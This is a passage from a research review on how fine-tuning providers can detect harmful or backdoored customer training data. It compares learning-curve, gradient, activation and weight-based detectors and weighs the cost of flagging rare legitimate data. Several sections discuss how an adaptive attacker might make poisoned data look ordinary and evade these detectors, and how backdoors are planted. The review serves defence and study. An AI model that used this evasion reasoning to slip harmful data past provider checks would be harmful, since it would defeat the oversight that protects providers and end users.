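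In the main test, Parekh fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on medical advice, some of it harmful. CANARY had an AUC of 1.000 when 1% of the examples were harmful, whereas a method based on the model's outputs detected nothing until the share reached 7.5%. With the threshold set two standard deviations above the average for clean models, CANARY caught every contaminated model. Parekh puts the false-positive rate below 2.5% "by construction". That is the rate a normal distribution would imply, and it was not measured by counting false alarms on a large set of customer jobs.

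The result also varied between models. Parekh reports an AUC of at least 0.95 for three of four models at 5% harmful data, and estimates the method's limit for one of them at about 4.5%.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, use only the weights. Their method, TRACE, starts with reference models that the auditor has fine-tuned on purely harmful, purely safe or purely useful data. It then describes the weight change in an unknown model as a mixture of harmful and non-harmful reference changes:

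score = harmful coefficient / (harmful coefficient + non-harmful coefficient)

If the best fit has coefficients of 0.3 and 0.9, the score is 0.25. The score rises with the harmful ratio, but a score of 0.25 doesn't mean that 25% of the data was harmful. Across 760 fine-tuned models with known harmful ratios, the rank correlation between score and ratio was at least 0.986 for each of four base models.

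The TRACE score responds to what the model learned to do as well as to the topic of the data. Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same harmful prompts, giving one model harmful answers and the other refusals. TRACE distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.988, compared with 0.744 for a measure of how far the weights had moved, regardless of direction.

Bao and colleagues also tested CANARY on models with seven or eight billion parameters, where its AUC was only 0.66 to 0.73, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for TRACE in the same four settings. They had to adapt CANARY to their setup, which may have put it at a disadvantage, but the gap is large enough to doubt that CANARY's near-perfect results carry over to other models and kinds of harm. TRACE hasn't had a comparable outside test, and its AUCs don't show how many harmful jobs a provider would catch at a false-positive rate of 1%.

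### Comparison with learning curves

The methods differ most in what a provider must have before it can use them, and in whether they point to particular examples.

| Method | What the provider needs | Main extra work | What it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning curves | Losses from several points in training | Scoring the file at each checkpoint | Examples |
| Gradient matching | Harmful prompts with harmful and safe answers | A gradient for every example | Examples |
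| SQSD | Harmful data and safety-training data | Reference training runs, then gradients for every example | Examples |
| LARF and DataShield | Harmful prompts with harmful and safe answers | About one forward pass per example | Examples |
| RepT | A known bad output | A forward and a backward pass per example | Examples and words |
| Auditing agent | The file and both models | About 20 steps by an agent | Whole jobs |
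| CANARY | Both models and some clean fine-tuned ones | Training a sparse autoencoder once per base model | Whole jobs |
| TRACE | Both models' weights | 12 to 24 reference training runs per base model | Whole jobs |

The main advantage of learning curves is that they need no examples of harm. Nearly all the alternatives that flag training examples depend on a reference set of harmful answers, so, like ForgetFilter, they handle unfamiliar kinds of harm poorly. The compute these alternatives need is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Reddy and colleagues computed gradients for all of Tulu 3 in about an hour on eight high-end GPUs by using only the last four blocks of a small model. DataShield's single pass over the file takes less compute than recording losses at five checkpoints.

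None of these studies compares its method with a learning curve, so none directly measures how much better direction works than speed. The closest comparison is with SEAL, the ranking method described earlier, which uses losses but also trains on safe data. In filtering tests by Zhang and colleagues, SEAL's harmful scores on DirectHarm4 were 2 to 17 points higher than DataShield's. But they were lower than gradient matching's for every model and dataset, so a signal based on loss isn't necessarily worse than one based on gradients.

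The same paper's other results for SEAL are less trustworthy. The paper reports that fine-tuning on SEAL's 1,000 highest-ranked examples and on its 1,000 lowest-ranked ones gave harmful scores that were identical to two decimal places in 16 of 18 comparisons. Separate training runs on different data would almost never agree that closely.

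## The cost to rare but legitimate data

Any signal a provider uses will flag some benign examples, and these mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly across the customer's file. Suppose a hardware store uploads 5,000 support conversations, three of which are about a discontinued pump. The other 4,997 teach the model almost nothing about the pump, so its loss on those three answers may stay high until it memorizes them. The loss on a mislabeled example also stays high, though for a different reason, so the learning curves can look the same.

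### Why models need to memorize rare examples

This matters because, as Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, a model often has to memorize rare examples to be accurate. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of birds photographed from different angles. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so the distribution has a long tail, and many subpopulations appear exactly once in the dataset.

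Memorizing such a single example is worthwhile if its subpopulation makes up about one in n cases outside the dataset, where n is the size of the training set. The model will then probably encounter more cases from it, and memorizing the example improves accuracy on the whole subpopulation. If the subpopulation is far rarer, memorizing gains almost nothing. A single example looks the same in both situations, so a model can't memorize the useful ones without memorizing the outliers too.

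Feldman defines memorization by comparing models trained with and without the example:

memorization = P(model gives the assigned label | trained with the example) − P(model gives the assigned label | trained without it)

If the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.10, the score is 0.85. The main theorem, slightly simplified, puts a price on failing to memorize:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × expected number of single examples the model gets wrong

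Here τ is the likely frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once. Feldman calculates τ for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation, and τ is about 0.47/50,000. With ten classes, a model that guessed on those examples would get about 90% of them wrong, which adds about 7 percentage points to its error. The lowest achievable error is about 15%.

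The argument even covers some mislabeled examples. If an example is the only one of its kind, the model should learn its label as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other, even if it turns out to be wrong. The model has no such reason to learn a wrong label in a well-represented subpopulation, because it can infer the right one from the other members. Learning curves are good at catching errors in well-represented subpopulations, but they provide little evidence that the label on a one-of-a-kind example is wrong.

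Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on images. They trained thousands of models on random 70% subsets of the data and compared the models that had seen each example with those that hadn't. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing all of them reduced accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random.

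That difference is fairly small, but the memorized images included outliers and wrong labels as well as useful rare cases, so the average probably understates the value of the useful ones. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, on which one or more memorized training images each raised accuracy by at least 15 percentage points. For 1,298 of these, only one training image had such an effect. A filter that deleted that training image would noticeably reduce accuracy on the corresponding test image but barely change overall accuracy.

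*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022) found the same pattern in text, using a small language model as a classifier. Removing the most memorized 30% of a set of movie reviews lowered accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for removing a random 30%. The most memorized reviews were often correct but oddly worded, like one that praises a film for having no clear hero or villain. In a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, a highly memorized example depended on the fact that an iPod is an mp3 player, a pairing that appeared only once in the training data.

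Customers often fine-tune a model to teach it facts like that. A modern language model has already learned what an iPod is, so it would have less to memorize from general data than the older model did, but it won't have learned about the hardware store's pump. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized rare examples may also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. However, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear whether some of the theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

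### Does forgetting spare rare examples?

Maini and colleagues tested whether their forgetting measure confuses rare examples with bad ones. CIFAR-100 has 20 broad classes, each made up of five subgroups. The researchers trained a model to recognize only the broad classes and gave the five subgroups in each class 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. To separate the effect of subgroup size from other differences in difficulty, they shuffled which subgroup got which size and averaged over 20 versions of the dataset.

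Learning time closely tracked subgroup size, with the smallest subgroups learned last, while forgetting time had very little to do with size. This fits the results from removing images, where the late-learned ones were more valuable than the early-forgotten ones. For a provider worried about losing rare data, forgetting time looks like the safer signal.

However, the smallest subgroup was fairly large. When Maini and colleagues split the dataset in two, a subgroup of 32 images left about 16 in each half, and the 16 in the second half would help the model remember the 16 in the first. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a group of three. Their theorem does cover an example whose group is missing from the second half, but only for a simple linear model.

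Nobody seems to have repeated the subgroup experiment on text. Maini and colleagues' short list of forgotten movie-review sentences can't show how the method treats rare ones. ForgetFilter also differs from the subgroup experiment in that its second round of training uses the provider's safe examples, which may not include any from the customer's groups, common or rare. In that round, the model might forget an answer it memorized from one example more easily than a kind of answer it learned from hundreds of similar examples.

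Zhao and colleagues report forgetting rates averaged over broad categories, such as all the ordinary questions and instructions in a file. If 2% of those examples had a forgetting rate of 0.5 and the rest had 0.05, the average would be 0.059. That is below the default threshold of 0.1, yet the filter could delete most of the rare group. A provider could easily check this by planting harmless groups of different sizes in a test file and measuring each group's forgetting rate.

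### Filters that remove minority groups

The evidence is more direct for methods based on loss. In *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (2021), Roh, Whang and colleagues used COMPAS, a dataset of 5,278 criminal defendants, to predict who would reoffend. They divided the records into four groups by gender and outcome. The smallest group had the highest loss at every epoch, so a filter that keeps low-loss examples would discard a larger share of that group than of any other, no matter when the provider applied it.

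They then flipped some of the labels and ran such a filter. The filter made the model more accurate, and the benefit grew with the number of wrong labels. It also widened the gaps between men and women on two standard fairness measures. The model was a simple logistic regression on tabular data, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models, but the mechanism should. Hu and colleagues' scheduler, which lowers the weight of customer examples with above-average loss, would have the same tendency.

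A study of toxic tweets shows what a training-dynamics filter can do to the content of a text dataset. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, used data maps to pick out the easiest and hardest thirds of a dataset of 86,000 tweets. They then measured the correlation between certain words and the label "toxic":

| Tweets kept | Neutral identity words | Slurs and other possibly offensive identity terms | Swear words |
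|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Random third | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Easiest third | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Hardest third | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.58 |

Keeping the easiest examples, as small-loss selection does, strengthened every one of these associations, probably because harmless tweets containing a swear word or the word "Muslim" are harder to learn, so the filter drops many of them. The effect on the trained model was less clear. A model trained on the easiest third was worse overall at identifying toxic tweets that contained these words, but it wrongly flagged fewer harmless tweets with neutral identity words or swear words. Zhou and colleagues found this surprising, and it is a reason not to infer a model's biases directly from its filtered data.

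Content filters, which classify the text itself instead of tracking training, have a similar problem. According to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), blocking pornographic material in web data also removes LGBTQ+ text and African American English. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports the same problem with a word list used to clean C4, a large collection of web text, and *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) reports more generally that removing toxic text marginalizes dialects and mentions of minorities. A provider that switched from learning curves to a content filter would therefore replace one set of uneven errors with another.

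### Legitimate data that looks unsafe

Some customers' data are common within their own file but close to what the provider's safety training forbids. A hospital may need answers about lethal doses, and a law firm may need summaries of how a fraud worked. Their data can conflict with the safe reference set just as an attacker's would. Nobody seems to have measured how often a training-dynamics detector flags medical, legal or security records.

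A detector that treats high initial loss as a sign of harmful data may wrongly flag a customer's legitimate answers to safe questions that sound dangerous. Any model inclined to refuse such questions will start with a high loss on those answers. In one test, a model fine-tuned with the Bayesian Data Scheduler fully refused about a fifth of such questions.

Content-moderation data could be easier to handle. A typical example has an abusive message as its input and a single word, such as "threat", as its output. The loss covers only the output, so the learning curve depends on how well the model predicts the label, not on how unpleasant the message is. A content filter that reads the whole example may flag it because of the message. Comparing the answer with a refusal, as Antibody does, might cause the same problem, because the message alone may make an aligned model likely to refuse.

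Deleting toxic examples especially harms these customers. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing toxic text from pretraining data made a model less likely to produce toxic text but also less able to identify it.

Customers' complaints about existing checks give some idea of what happens when a provider gets this wrong. The complaints are mostly one-sided, and they concern content moderation and safety evaluations, not training dynamics. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a researcher classifying political discourse says OpenAI rejected a file for GPT-4o mini, though the same task had worked with GPT-3.5. Support advised modifying or removing the offending examples. The researcher objected that the results would then not be comparable with earlier ones, and tried SemEval 2018, a public benchmark of opinions on Twitter, but OpenAI blocked that too.

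Others in the thread couldn't find out what to fix. One customer removed the 17 of 900 examples that OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged, but the remaining 883 still failed. Another cut the file into pieces and submitted them one at a time. The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* had run the same public tool at a very strict threshold, and it flagged nothing. Microsoft's error message in the case Ayala described was more informative, giving the type of harm and the number of examples (70). Ayala's organization already had permission to change the content filters on its deployed models, but the permission didn't cover the check on training data.

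Checks after training can also be wrong, and by then the customer has paid for the run. The customer in *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?* says that a false flag for harassment wasted a $500 job on a specialized programming language. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer repeated a job that had passed, using the same data and settings, and the new model failed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, which suggests the fault was OpenAI's.

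Customers can also be wrong about whether their data was rejected by mistake. In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, wguo6358 complained that OpenAI was rejecting harmless photos of industrial sites, then realized that some of them accidentally showed human faces, which the policy forbids. A provider therefore can't estimate its false-positive rate by counting complaints. It would need people to check a random sample of what it flags, separately for different kinds of customers.

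### Base rates

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when harmful data are scarce. If h is the harmful ratio, then

precision = (recall × h) / [recall × h + false-positive rate × (1 − h)]

The hypothetical detector described earlier, with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, had a precision of 15% when 1% of examples were harmful. Its precision would be 86% if 25% of examples were harmful, and less than 2% if 0.1% were. To reach 90% precision when 1% of examples are harmful, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

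Zhao and colleagues report only F1 for ForgetFilter, so estimating its precision at a lower harmful ratio requires an extra assumption. If precision and recall for harmful answers were equal when those answers made up 25% of the data, both were 68.7% and the false-positive rate was 10.4%. At a harmful ratio of 1%, those rates would give a precision of only about 6%. The rates estimated earlier from all three ratios (59% recall and 4% false positives) would give about 13%.

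The next table applies these rates, and some from other studies, to a file with 100 bad examples and 9,900 good ones. All the rows are illustrations. The methods are meant to detect different kinds of bad data, and their error rates come from different datasets.

| Detector | Bad examples flagged | Good examples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, 90% recall and 5% false positives | 90 | 495 | 15% |
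| ForgetFilter, if precision equaled recall | 69 | 1,033 | 6% |
| ForgetFilter, rates that fit all three ratios | 59 | 396 | 13% |
| Moderation model on harmful text | 92 | 356 | 21% |
| SEEP on backdoors in news articles | 100 | 1,327 | 7% |
| SEEP on backdoors in questions and passages | 100 | 40 | 72% |
| PIPD on backdoors in images | 100 | 6 | 94% |

The figures for the training-based methods may also be too favorable, because researchers measured them on data with far more than 1% bad examples. Most customers presumably upload nothing harmful, so every flag on their data is a false alarm.

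A provider can't reliably tell whether a file contains harmful data from the share of examples flagged, because the false-positive rate varies too much between datasets. GradSentry flagged less than 1% of some clean files and 10.6% of another. The hypothetical detector flags 5% of a clean file and 5.85% of one that is 1% harmful. With 10,000 examples, chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large if every false alarm were independent. But the difference is much smaller than the variation between clean files, so a rate of 5.85% could also come from a customer whose data is unusual but harmless.

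Averages can also conceal harm to rare groups. Suppose 200 of the 9,900 benign examples belong to rare groups, and the detector flags 40% of them but only 4.3% of the others. Its overall false-positive rate is still 5%. If questions about those groups make up 2% of what users ask, and the model's accuracy on them falls from 80% to 50%, overall accuracy drops only 0.6 percentage points. The customer might not notice the problem until a user asks about one of those groups.

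### Larger files make detection harder

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that diluting harmful examples with clean data mostly doesn't protect a model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and mixed in between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the file. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and a similar one when they trained models of different sizes from scratch.

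If an attack needs a fixed number of examples, the base-rate problem gets worse as the file grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the attack needs 100. When the file grows from 10,000 examples to 100,000, the hypothetical detector still catches 90 of them, but it flags about ten times as many benign examples, and precision falls from 15% to under 2%. To keep precision at 15%, the provider would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5%. An attacker can lower precision this way just by adding ordinary data, which Clarke and colleagues found can even strengthen some backdoors.

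The result may not hold for harmful examples without a trigger, because the clean data could then include safe answers to similar requests, which would work against the harmful ones. Most of the experiments on harmful ratios kept the file size fixed, so the number of harmful examples and their share rose together, and the results can't separate their effects.

### Responding to a flag

Deleting flagged examples is the simplest response, and it needs the highest precision. At 15% precision, a provider deletes more than five benign examples for every harmful one. Deletion may also fail to stop the attack, since a backdoor can survive when some of its examples remain. A customer with a large, repetitive file may lose little, but for one who has 50 examples or needs the model to handle unusual cases, deletion could defeat the purpose of fine-tuning.

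Lowering an example's weight to near zero amounts to deleting it, and the customer is less likely to find out. The protection is also uneven. Antibody, for example, has a much higher harmful score on open-ended instructions. By contrast, Zheng and Jiang recommend giving highly memorized examples more weight, or collecting more like them, to improve the model on small groups. A provider can't tell from a slow learning curve alone whether to raise or lower an example's weight.

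Limiting how much a filter can take from each group would help. Roh and colleagues cap each group's share of the selected data, adjust the caps during training, and give extra weight to any group that falls short. Their method matched or beat an earlier one that needed additional clean data. However, it requires knowing which group each record belongs to, and a file of conversations doesn't include that information. A provider could group examples by topic automatically, but automatic grouping is most likely to miss the smallest groups.

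A provider could also measure whether a suspicious example is useful. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, points out that training on either a mislabeled example or a useful rare one has a large effect on the model's prediction for that example, but only the useful one also improves its prediction on some test example. Many customers upload a validation file, which the provider could use for this test. But the test would work only if the file contained the same rare cases, and a malicious customer could fill it with harmful examples.

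Human review avoids many of these errors when a reader can recognize the problem. In a file of 10,000 examples, the hypothetical detector flags 585, which would take nearly ten hours to read at a minute each. If a second, independent detector with the same error rates screened those 585, it would leave 81 harmful examples and about 25 benign ones. Reading them would take less than two hours, but the second detector would miss nine more harmful examples. Two detectors that both rely on loss wouldn't be independent, because both would tend to misclassify the same rare examples. Pairing a learning curve with a content filter should work better.

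Reviewers can also correct an example instead of removing it. Zhou and colleagues tried automating this by having GPT-3 translate tweets in African American English into a majority dialect, then relabeling a tweet as harmless if its translation was no longer classified as toxic. This reduced the link between dialect and toxicity more effectively than filtering or changing the training method. But reviewers need context. The people who first labeled those tweets saw only the text, and Zhou and colleagues found many errors in their labels. An outside reviewer reading a hospital's file might do no better, and reading won't reveal safety-degrading examples.

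The customer usually has the missing context. A provider could show the hardware store its three flagged conversations, ask whether the pump is real and whether users will ask about it, and request more examples like them. In Feldman's argument, the difficulty comes from having only one example of a kind, so even a few more would help show whether a group is real and make it easier for the model to learn. Asking takes little of the provider's time and lets someone who knows the task decide.

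An attacker can answer the same questions, and learns something from being asked. In the image thread, someone apparently on OpenAI's staff says the company first kept its error messages vague to prevent abuse. I think asking is still the best first response when an example is only slow to learn and its content looks harmless, because deleting it is very likely to be a mistake. If the answer in the example is itself dangerous, the provider has a reason to act regardless of the learning curve, and the customer should have to support their explanation with some evidence.

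## Whether an attacker can make harmful data look ordinary

Most of the detection rates so far come from data that nobody designed to fool the detector. An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and chooses data to evade it. How well this works depends on what the attacker can see and change, and on whether data can look ordinary to the detector and still do damage.

### What the attacker controls

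As in Hu and colleagues' threat model, the attacker writes the file and the provider does the training. The provider therefore chooses the optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into changes in the weights), the safe reference set and when to record losses. But customers can often change training settings that affect the learning curves. A provider could prevent this by recording the curves in a separate run with its own settings, but it would have to pay for that run.

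An attacker can also practice on another model. Some of the models Microsoft offers for fine-tuning have public weights, so anyone with the hardware can measure the initial loss of those models on any example. For a closed model, an attacker could estimate the loss using a similar open model, though it isn't clear how accurate the estimate would be. AUM rankings barely changed between different image networks, and SQSD scores from an 8-billion-parameter model also worked for a 32-billion-parameter one. This kind of transfer helps providers screen data with less compute, but it also helps attackers. However, the loss on a harmful answer depends heavily on a model's safety training, which differs between developers.

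An attacker couldn't learn the provider's thresholds or safe reference set from an open model. The reference set may not be much of a secret, though, since Hu and colleagues note that suitable data are publicly available, and they took their own safe set from a version of BeaverTails. A provider that uses a public collection gives up one of its few advantages over an attacker. The provider also reveals a little information each time it accepts or rejects a file.

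### Why evasion may be possible

A learning curve measures how easily a model learns an example, not how harmful the example is. The two are related because safety training makes openly harmful answers improbable, so their loss starts high. But damaging text can start with a low loss if the model already assigns it a high probability, as with a long, obliging answer about family dinners.

A model can also learn triggered examples without acquiring a working backdoor. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) trained four language models on 10,000 triggered examples whose trigger followed a rule too complex for ordinary training to discover. The models got 82% to 87% of the training examples right but did no better than chance on new inputs. A learning curve would have shown the models learning the examples even though the backdoor did not work.

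A detector that scores each example using only that example and a fixed model cannot find harm that lies only in a combination of examples. The same example could appear in a harmless file and in a file that is harmful because of what else it contains. It would get the same score in both, so the detector would either flag it in the harmless file or miss it in the harmful one. Clarke and colleagues studied a real case, in which poisoned number lists had no effect alone but produced a backdoor when mixed with ordinary lists. This limit applies to initial loss and to GradSentry's raw scores.

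It doesn't strictly apply to losses recorded during training, because every example in the file influences the model that produces them. In principle, a curve could change when a dangerous combination is present, but nobody seems to have shown this in practice. The provider would also still have one curve per example, when it needs to know the effect of a group. Testing groups directly soon takes too many training runs. If a provider sorted a file into 100 clusters and trained a model on every pair, it would need 4,950 runs, and it would still miss any effect that required three clusters.

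Harm can also occupy only a small part of an example, so averaging the loss over the whole answer would hide it. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that guardrail models blocked far fewer harmful examples when most of each example was useful, harmless material. A model may also learn a hidden behavior at an ordinary speed, which is probably why SEEP's curves alone failed against word substitution.

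### Why hiding may cost the attacker

The main reply is that data can't do damage without changing the model. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of poisoned image-text data, argues that an attacker can disguise many features of an example but can't remove its influence on training without losing the attack. Over the whole training run, the examples' small effects must add up to enough to change the model's behavior.

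That constrains the total influence, though, and a detector that scores examples one at a time measures only their separate effects. If an attack needs a total influence of 100 units, it could use 100 examples contributing one unit each or 10,000 contributing 0.01 each. The larger file is a real drawback for the attacker, but each of its examples would be much harder to tell from ordinary data. Each example's effect also depends on the direction of its gradient, which a learning curve doesn't record. So the reply seems stronger for methods that measure the model's overall drift, such as TRACE, than for learning curves.

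Some evidence suggests that making the training curve look ordinary would also weaken an attack. In the Anti-Backdoor Learning experiments, models generally learned stronger backdoors faster. *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) recommends monitoring the training loss as a countermeasure to its own attack, because the loss fell unusually fast even though the data looked harmless. But none of these attacks was designed to produce an ordinary curve, so the results don't show how much strength an attacker would lose by deliberately slowing the learning.

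*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) reports a similar pattern in an audit of finished models. Its method finds the three tasks on which a fine-tuned model's predictions differ most from the original model's, then looks for wording that recurs in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appears in the original's. In tests on 216 poisoned models, the detection score was strongly correlated with how often the attack succeeded, so weak attacks were the most likely to escape detection.

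Part of that correlation comes from the detector's design. It raises an alarm when the same new wording appears in at least 60% of answers, and Sun and colleagues chose 60% because they also count an attack as successful at that rate. An attacker who avoids the alarm by making the wording rarer has, almost by definition, weakened the attack. Learning speed has no such built-in link to success. To measure how much hiding from a learning curve weakens an attack, researchers would need to make harmful examples match benign curves more and more closely and record how much harm the finished model still does. No one seems to have published such a study.

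### Tests by the defenders

The Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS) has the most relevant tests among the loss-based defenses against harmful fine-tuning. "Adaptive" in its paper's title describes the defense, which adjusts to each file, rather than an attacker. Hu and colleagues kept BeaverTails as the source of safe data and took the harmful data from AdvBench and from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts likely to lead to toxic text. In another test, they added an identity-shifting prompt to every training example. The table gives harmful scores in percent.

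| Test | Harmful ratio | Booster | BDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 10% | 26.8 | 1.5 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 30% | 28.4 | 1.9 |
| AdvBench | 10% | 18.2 | 0.8 |
| AdvBench | 30% | 19.5 | 0.9 |
| Identity shifting | 10% | 16.2 | 1.6 |
| Identity shifting | 30% | 48.4 | 1.5 |
| Identity shifting | 60% | 77.4 | 1.5 |
| Identity shifting | 80% | 77.4 | 1.7 |

These results suggest that the defense doesn't depend on the safe set and the attack coming from the same collection, but they don't cover an attacker who targets the loss. Hu and colleagues expect harmful data to have a higher loss under a safety-trained model whatever the attacker's strategy, but an adaptive attacker would try to break that assumption. If a harmful example had a low loss early on, the feedback that suppresses openly harmful examples would work in its favor, because BDS would raise its weight, the model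 would learn it better and its loss would fall further.

The identity-shifting test also seems easier than the original attack, in which the requests were innocent. The test files still contained 10% to 80% harmful data.

Parekh tested CANARY, which compares a fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's, in three ways. Rewriting the harmful medical answers in a harmless-sounding clinical style left the AUC at 1.000 for every proportion of harmful data from 2% to 15%. Adding noise to the weight updates lowered it to between 0.953 and 0.980. Training with a rank-4 LoRA correction lowered it to between 0.815 and 0.862.

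Only the first of these is available to a customer who controls nothing but the data. The LoRA result is still worrying because providers use LoRA anyway. If CANARY works less well on low-rank updates, it could lose accuracy on ordinary jobs even without an attacker. Parekh argues that low-rank updates also limit how much harm an attacker can add, but doesn't report how harmful the LoRA models were. All three tests used a model with half a billion parameters, and CANARY did much worse when Bao and colleagues tried it on larger ones.

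Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry against a better-informed attacker, who knew the score, how GradSentry sets its threshold and which part of the model it examines. GradSentry still found every backdoor example in three question-answering datasets. F1 was at least 99.7% on two of them but about 72% on WebQA, where false alarms were already a problem. Without the filter, the attacks succeeded more than 98% of the time in five of six tests and 66% of the time in the other, so trying to hide usually did little to weaken them. However, the attacker had to keep the original trigger and malicious output. GradSentry may be detecting that output, so an attacker who could change it would be a harder test.

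The table summarizes the tests covered here and in earlier sections. GradSentry and CANARY don't use learning curves but are included for comparison.

| Method | What the tests varied | Attacker who adapted to the method |
|---|---|---|
| AUM, data maps and second-split forgetting | Labeling errors | None |
| ForgetFilter | Kind of harm, harmful ratio, safe data | None |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning and PIPD | Existing image backdoors | None |
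| SEEP | Four text triggers, share of backdoor examples | None |
| BDS | Source of harmful data, identity shifting | None |
| Antibody | Customer's task, learning rate, source of harmful data | None |
| GradSentry | Attacker's knowledge of the score and threshold | Yes, with trigger and output fixed |
| CANARY | Writing style, update noise, LoRA | Partly, through writing style |

These tests provide no direct evidence of how well the methods based on learning curves would withstand an attacker. The first group was designed to find accidental problems, so it is not surprising that nobody tested it against attacks.

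### Defending single tokens

When only part of an example is harmful, the provider has a reason to keep the useful part. An and colleagues propose a training method for this called Dual-Reference SFT (DR-SFT). It compares two fixed models, one aligned and one whose safety training the provider has undone by fine-tuning it on harmful data. If the second model assigns a token a much higher probability than the first does, the token is probably part of a harmful answer.

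DR-SFT uses this comparison to decide how much the customer's model learns from each token. With the settings in the experiments, the weight works out at approximately

weight of token = min[1, 2a/(a + b)]

where a is the token's probability under the aligned model and b is its probability under the broken one. If both give a token 0.01, it has full weight. If a is 0.01 and b is 0.5, the weight is about 0.04. Like TOSS, the method relies on a difference between models rather than on a learning curve.

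An and colleagues tested DR-SFT on examples that mixed harmful and useful material. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded after ordinary fine-tuning, followed by the percentage that succeeded after DR-SFT.

| Model | Math task, tested on HEx-PHI | Math task, tested on BeaverTails | Dialogue summaries, tested on HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 42.2 → 1.3 | 37.7 → 2.9 | 77.2 → 48.7 |
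| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 81.2 → 33.3 | 54.5 → 26.5 | 83.3 → 40.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 91.5 → 42.0 | 59.7 → 19.0 | 90.0 → 75.4 |

DR-SFT had the lowest attack success rate in every column for every model, even compared with two other defenses, and it lowered scores on the customer's task by at most about four points. But several of its rates are still far too high for a provider to accept. When the harmful examples stood alone, DR-SFT held the rate on HEx-PHI to between 1.8% and 3.9% for the same three models. Harm mixed into useful examples was therefore usually much harder to suppress, even for a method designed to handle that mixture.

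These results support working at the level of tokens more than they support DR-SFT in particular. An and colleagues acknowledge that DR-SFT may miss kinds of harm that the broken model never learned. They compared it with Lisa and another training method but not with BDS, and they didn't test it against an attacker who knew about the two reference models.

### What the theory of undetectable backdoors proves

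Some backdoors are provably undetectable under certain assumptions, but in these proofs the attacker is the company that trains the model, not the customer who supplies the data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a client pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it change the classifier's decision on any input by altering that input slightly. "Undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one.

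They construct two kinds of backdoor. The first can be added to any classifier using a digital signature scheme, which lets people verify who sent a message without being able to forge the sender's signature. Someone who can only query the model can't feasibly find a single input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. The second stays hidden even from someone who can inspect the weights and the training data. It works for certain simple models that rely on random features, and the proof assumes that some mathematical problems, including ones about lattices, are too hard to solve efficiently.

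In customer fine-tuning, by contrast, the provider does the training and the untrusted party supplies only the data. The first construction requires changing the model directly. The second requires tampering with the random numbers used in training, and it leaves the training data unchanged, so there would be no bad example to find with a learning curve. Someone who can only upload a file can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted through data would probably be detectable, since existing defenses can find statistical traces of them. This is an informal remark and doesn't guarantee that any particular detector will work.

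Kaneko proves a result closer to the provider's situation. Suppose an attacker's rule decides which inputs trigger the backdoor, and the model can learn the rule only from the labels on the training examples. If the trained model follows the rule on new inputs, a defender with an equally large set of labeled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore can't use labels alone to install a rule that is easy for the model to learn but cryptographically hard for the defender to recover.

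The experiments fit the proof. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of numbers, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was too complex to learn, both sides' models stayed at about 50%.

Kaneko's proof concerns recovering a backdoor's secret rule, which is a different task from detecting that such a rule exists. It assumes the defender has examples already labeled by whether they trigger the backdoor. A provider screening a new file doesn't have those labels, and finding the attacker's examples in the file is the original problem. The proof also doesn't cover training inputs that an attacker has optimized using the secret rule. It therefore removes one reason for pessimism but doesn't show that a provider can screen a file successfully.

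### Secret reference data and combined signals

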